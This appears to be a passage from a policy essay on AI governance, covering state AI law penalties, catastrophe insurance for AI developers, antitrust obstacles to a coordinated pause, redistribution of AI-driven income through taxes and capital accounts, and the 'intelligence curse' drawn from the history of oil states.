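A fine of $1 million is less than a day's sales for even the smallest company that New York's law covers. In the earlier example of two firms and a safeguard, each firm gained $3 million by dropping its testing. A firm that was certain to be fined $1 million would still gain $2 million.

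Publicity may matter more than a fine, because customers who read about an incident can switch suppliers and victims can use the report in court. Audits could also let each developer see whether its rivals have kept their safeguards.

Under these laws, a company can also face legal consequences for breaking its own published policy. This makes its promises more believable but gives it a reason to promise less. California lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change, so the law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

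It is unclear how long the state laws will last. The White House (2026) has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, though it had not become law by July. OpenAI instead wants Congress to copy the state rules into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The EU has deferred parts of its AI Act, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Pessimists can cite both the US proposal and the EU delay, but a government may also postpone a rule because it is badly drafted, and Illinois went further than California during the same period.

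A more general difficulty is that governments act slowly compared with the pace of AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, but the audits begin about 18 months later. In Gan's model, three racing developers also take about 18 months to get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists.

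### When insurance makes companies more careful

Courts can make a company pay for harm, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and runs a 2% risk each year of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve the risk. It would save the developer an average of $100 million a year in damages, which is half of what the precaution costs.

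| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the developer |
|---|---|
| It could pay for all the damage | $1 billion |
| It can lose only its $10 billion | $100 million |
| It has full insurance at a fixed price | Nothing |
| It has full insurance priced according to its risk | $1 billion |

Because its assets are limited, the developer skips a precaution worth five times its cost. Insurance at a fixed price makes this worse because the insurer now bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance helps only if the insurer can tell how dangerous the developer is and charges accordingly.

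Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers regulate their clients well enough to reduce harm overall. Insurers can inspect clients, refuse to cover careless ones and pay for safety research. But they have also underpriced their policies to win market share, and encouraged clients to adopt safety measures that were only for show. Competition between insurers can therefore undo the restraint that insurance is supposed to place on competing AI developers.

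Trout proposes that one specialised insurer cover the few major developers against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each developer would then lose money when a rival had an accident, giving it a reason to want that rival inspected. The law would have to make such insurance compulsory and stop a developer from insuring itself through a company it owns. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research.

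Insurers would still have to price accidents that have never happened, and none could pay for damage on the scale of human extinction. Trout sees less need for insurance against small accidents and accidents that hurt customers, because customers already punish companies for them, as they do in Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbots.

### Why it may be illegal to slow down together

If every developer slowed down at once, none would fall behind. The Anthropic Institute said in June that Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which protects competition, might forbid such an agreement.

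The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. American courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, including deals between rivals to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

The legal risk grows with the strength of the agreement. A company that pauses on its own is safe because it has agreed to nothing. In one proposed scheme, developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, tell each other when a model failed, and pause work on similar ones. This would be easier to defend if each developer signed a separate contract with a shared auditor than if the developers made a pact directly with each other. But the commitments, inspections and punishments for cheating that make a pause work are also what a prosecutor would use to prove an illegal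 agreement.

Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from individual states.

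Felstead earlier suggested in Lawfare that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise to weigh the benefits of honest safety cooperation instead of condemning it outright. A law requiring every developer to stop at a defined danger threshold would raise fewer antitrust problems, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy, but Felstead doubts that Congress will pass one soon.

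There are good reasons to keep any exemption narrow. Companies allowed to meet to discuss delays can also discuss prices, and a shared delay would let them sell their existing models for longer without new competition.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by holding back without a formal agreement, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. Antitrust law would have as much trouble stopping this as it has stopping AI agents from keeping prices high without an agreement. Laws that require disclosure could therefore help more than the size of their fines suggests, because they would let developers see what the others are doing.

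### How taxes and payments could replace wages

A slower or safer race would still leave people without wages if AI took over their work. Anthropic has proposed capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, but it doesn't help people who can't find work. If a call-centre worker moves from a job paying $20 an hour to one paying $16, for example, it might pay $2 of the missing $4.

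A government could instead tax the owners of capital and pay everyone the same amount:

payment per person = tax rate × owners' share of income × national income per person

National income per person in the United States is roughly $90,000. If the labour share is 60%, about $54,000 of that is pay. In the table's scenario, pay later falls to $9,000 per person.

| | National income per person | Owners' share | Payment from a 25% tax on owners | Tax rate that would make up for lost pay |
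|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $90,000 | 40% | $9,000 | None needed |
| Same size, little paid work | $90,000 | 90% | $20,250 | 56% |
| Twice as large | $180,000 | 95% | $42,750 | 26% |
| Ten times as large | $900,000 | 99% | $222,750 | 5% |

Redistribution is easy if the economy becomes much richer, but hard if jobs disappear before it grows. Actual tax rates would have to be higher, because governments would also lose most of their current tax revenue from wages, and owners need part of their income to replace worn-out equipment.

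A tax on each automated task would make firms automate less, but a tax on profit would leave the most profitable amount of automation roughly the same, because it takes a share of whatever a firm earns. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example of a sector with ten firms, a firm that automates a task bears $3.50 of the $35 in sales that the sector loses. A tax of $31.50 per task would make the firm bear the whole loss, so it would automate only as much as the ten firms together would want. But nobody knows these amounts for the real economy, and a tax set too high would block automation that makes people better off.

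Governments also compete for companies. If one country taxes data centres heavily, the owners may build the next ones elsewhere. This competition seems to have pushed down the average corporate tax rate around the world, from about 40% in 1980 to under 25%. But rich countries still collect about as much corporate tax relative to GDP as they did in 1980, partly because profits have grown and governments have closed loopholes.

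Public ownership avoids some of this. A government with a tenth of a company's shares gets a tenth of the dividends wherever the company puts its machines. But the government also profits when the company moves fast, which gives it a reason to enforce safety rules less strictly.

Capital accounts give the shares to individuals, whose income would then be harder to cut off. The accounts would have to be large to provide much income. The US government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 10% return, that grows to about $5,600 by the child's eighteenth birthday and could then pay $560 a year.

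National schemes also leave out most of the people AI may displace. A Filipino call-centre worker, for example, would have no claim on a dividend paid to Americans. If the United States shared a tenth of its current national income with everyone on Earth, each person would get about $375 a year.

### The intelligence curse

Payments also continue only while the government wants to make them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that it may not want to. A government funded by taxes on people's work has to keep those people healthy, educated and fairly content. In some states funded by oil revenue, rulers have enriched themselves and neglected everyone else. Drago and Laine expect AI to put governments and companies everywhere in a similar position. They want people to own and control AI that makes them more useful, and they want stronger democracies,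 so that nobody has to rely on a ruler's goodwill.

Several resource-rich countries avoided this. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969. It put much of the money into a public fund, and its politicians generally spend only about 3% of the fund each year. In 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or some $350,000 per Norwegian. Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries when it found diamonds in 1967, soon after independence. It kept holding elections and built schools and roads. In 2024, after diamond sales slumped, voters removed the party that had governed since independence, and it left office peacefully.

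Kuwait has much less democracy, and its emir suspended parliament in 2024, but it has treated its citizens generously. Oil money pays for free health care and a great many government jobs. Foreigners, who make up most of the population, get far less. A government can evidently provide for people it doesn't need, but it can also choose who receives the benefits.

Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. When oil revenue fell, the governor halved the 2016 payment, and politicians have argued about the amount since. The dividend has survived because Alaskans vote, but it is smaller than the amount set by the original formula.

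The evidence from wider comparisons is less clear. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil began to harm democracy around 1980, after governments had taken control of the revenue from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters who receives the money first. A large state-owned stake in AI companies might recreate the problem that Drago and Laine describe, while shares in people's own accounts might not.

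These cases count against the idea that easy revenue inevitably corrupts a government, and they suggest that it helps to have working institutions before the money arrives. But every one of these governments still needed people. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion and spent oil money on schools, hospitals and roads partly to win people over. Even the harshest oil state has needed soldiers who would obey orders and officials who would turn up for work. Drago and Laine are concerned with a government that could replace the soldiers and officials too. No resource-rich country has yet had such a government, so these cases don't show what one would do.
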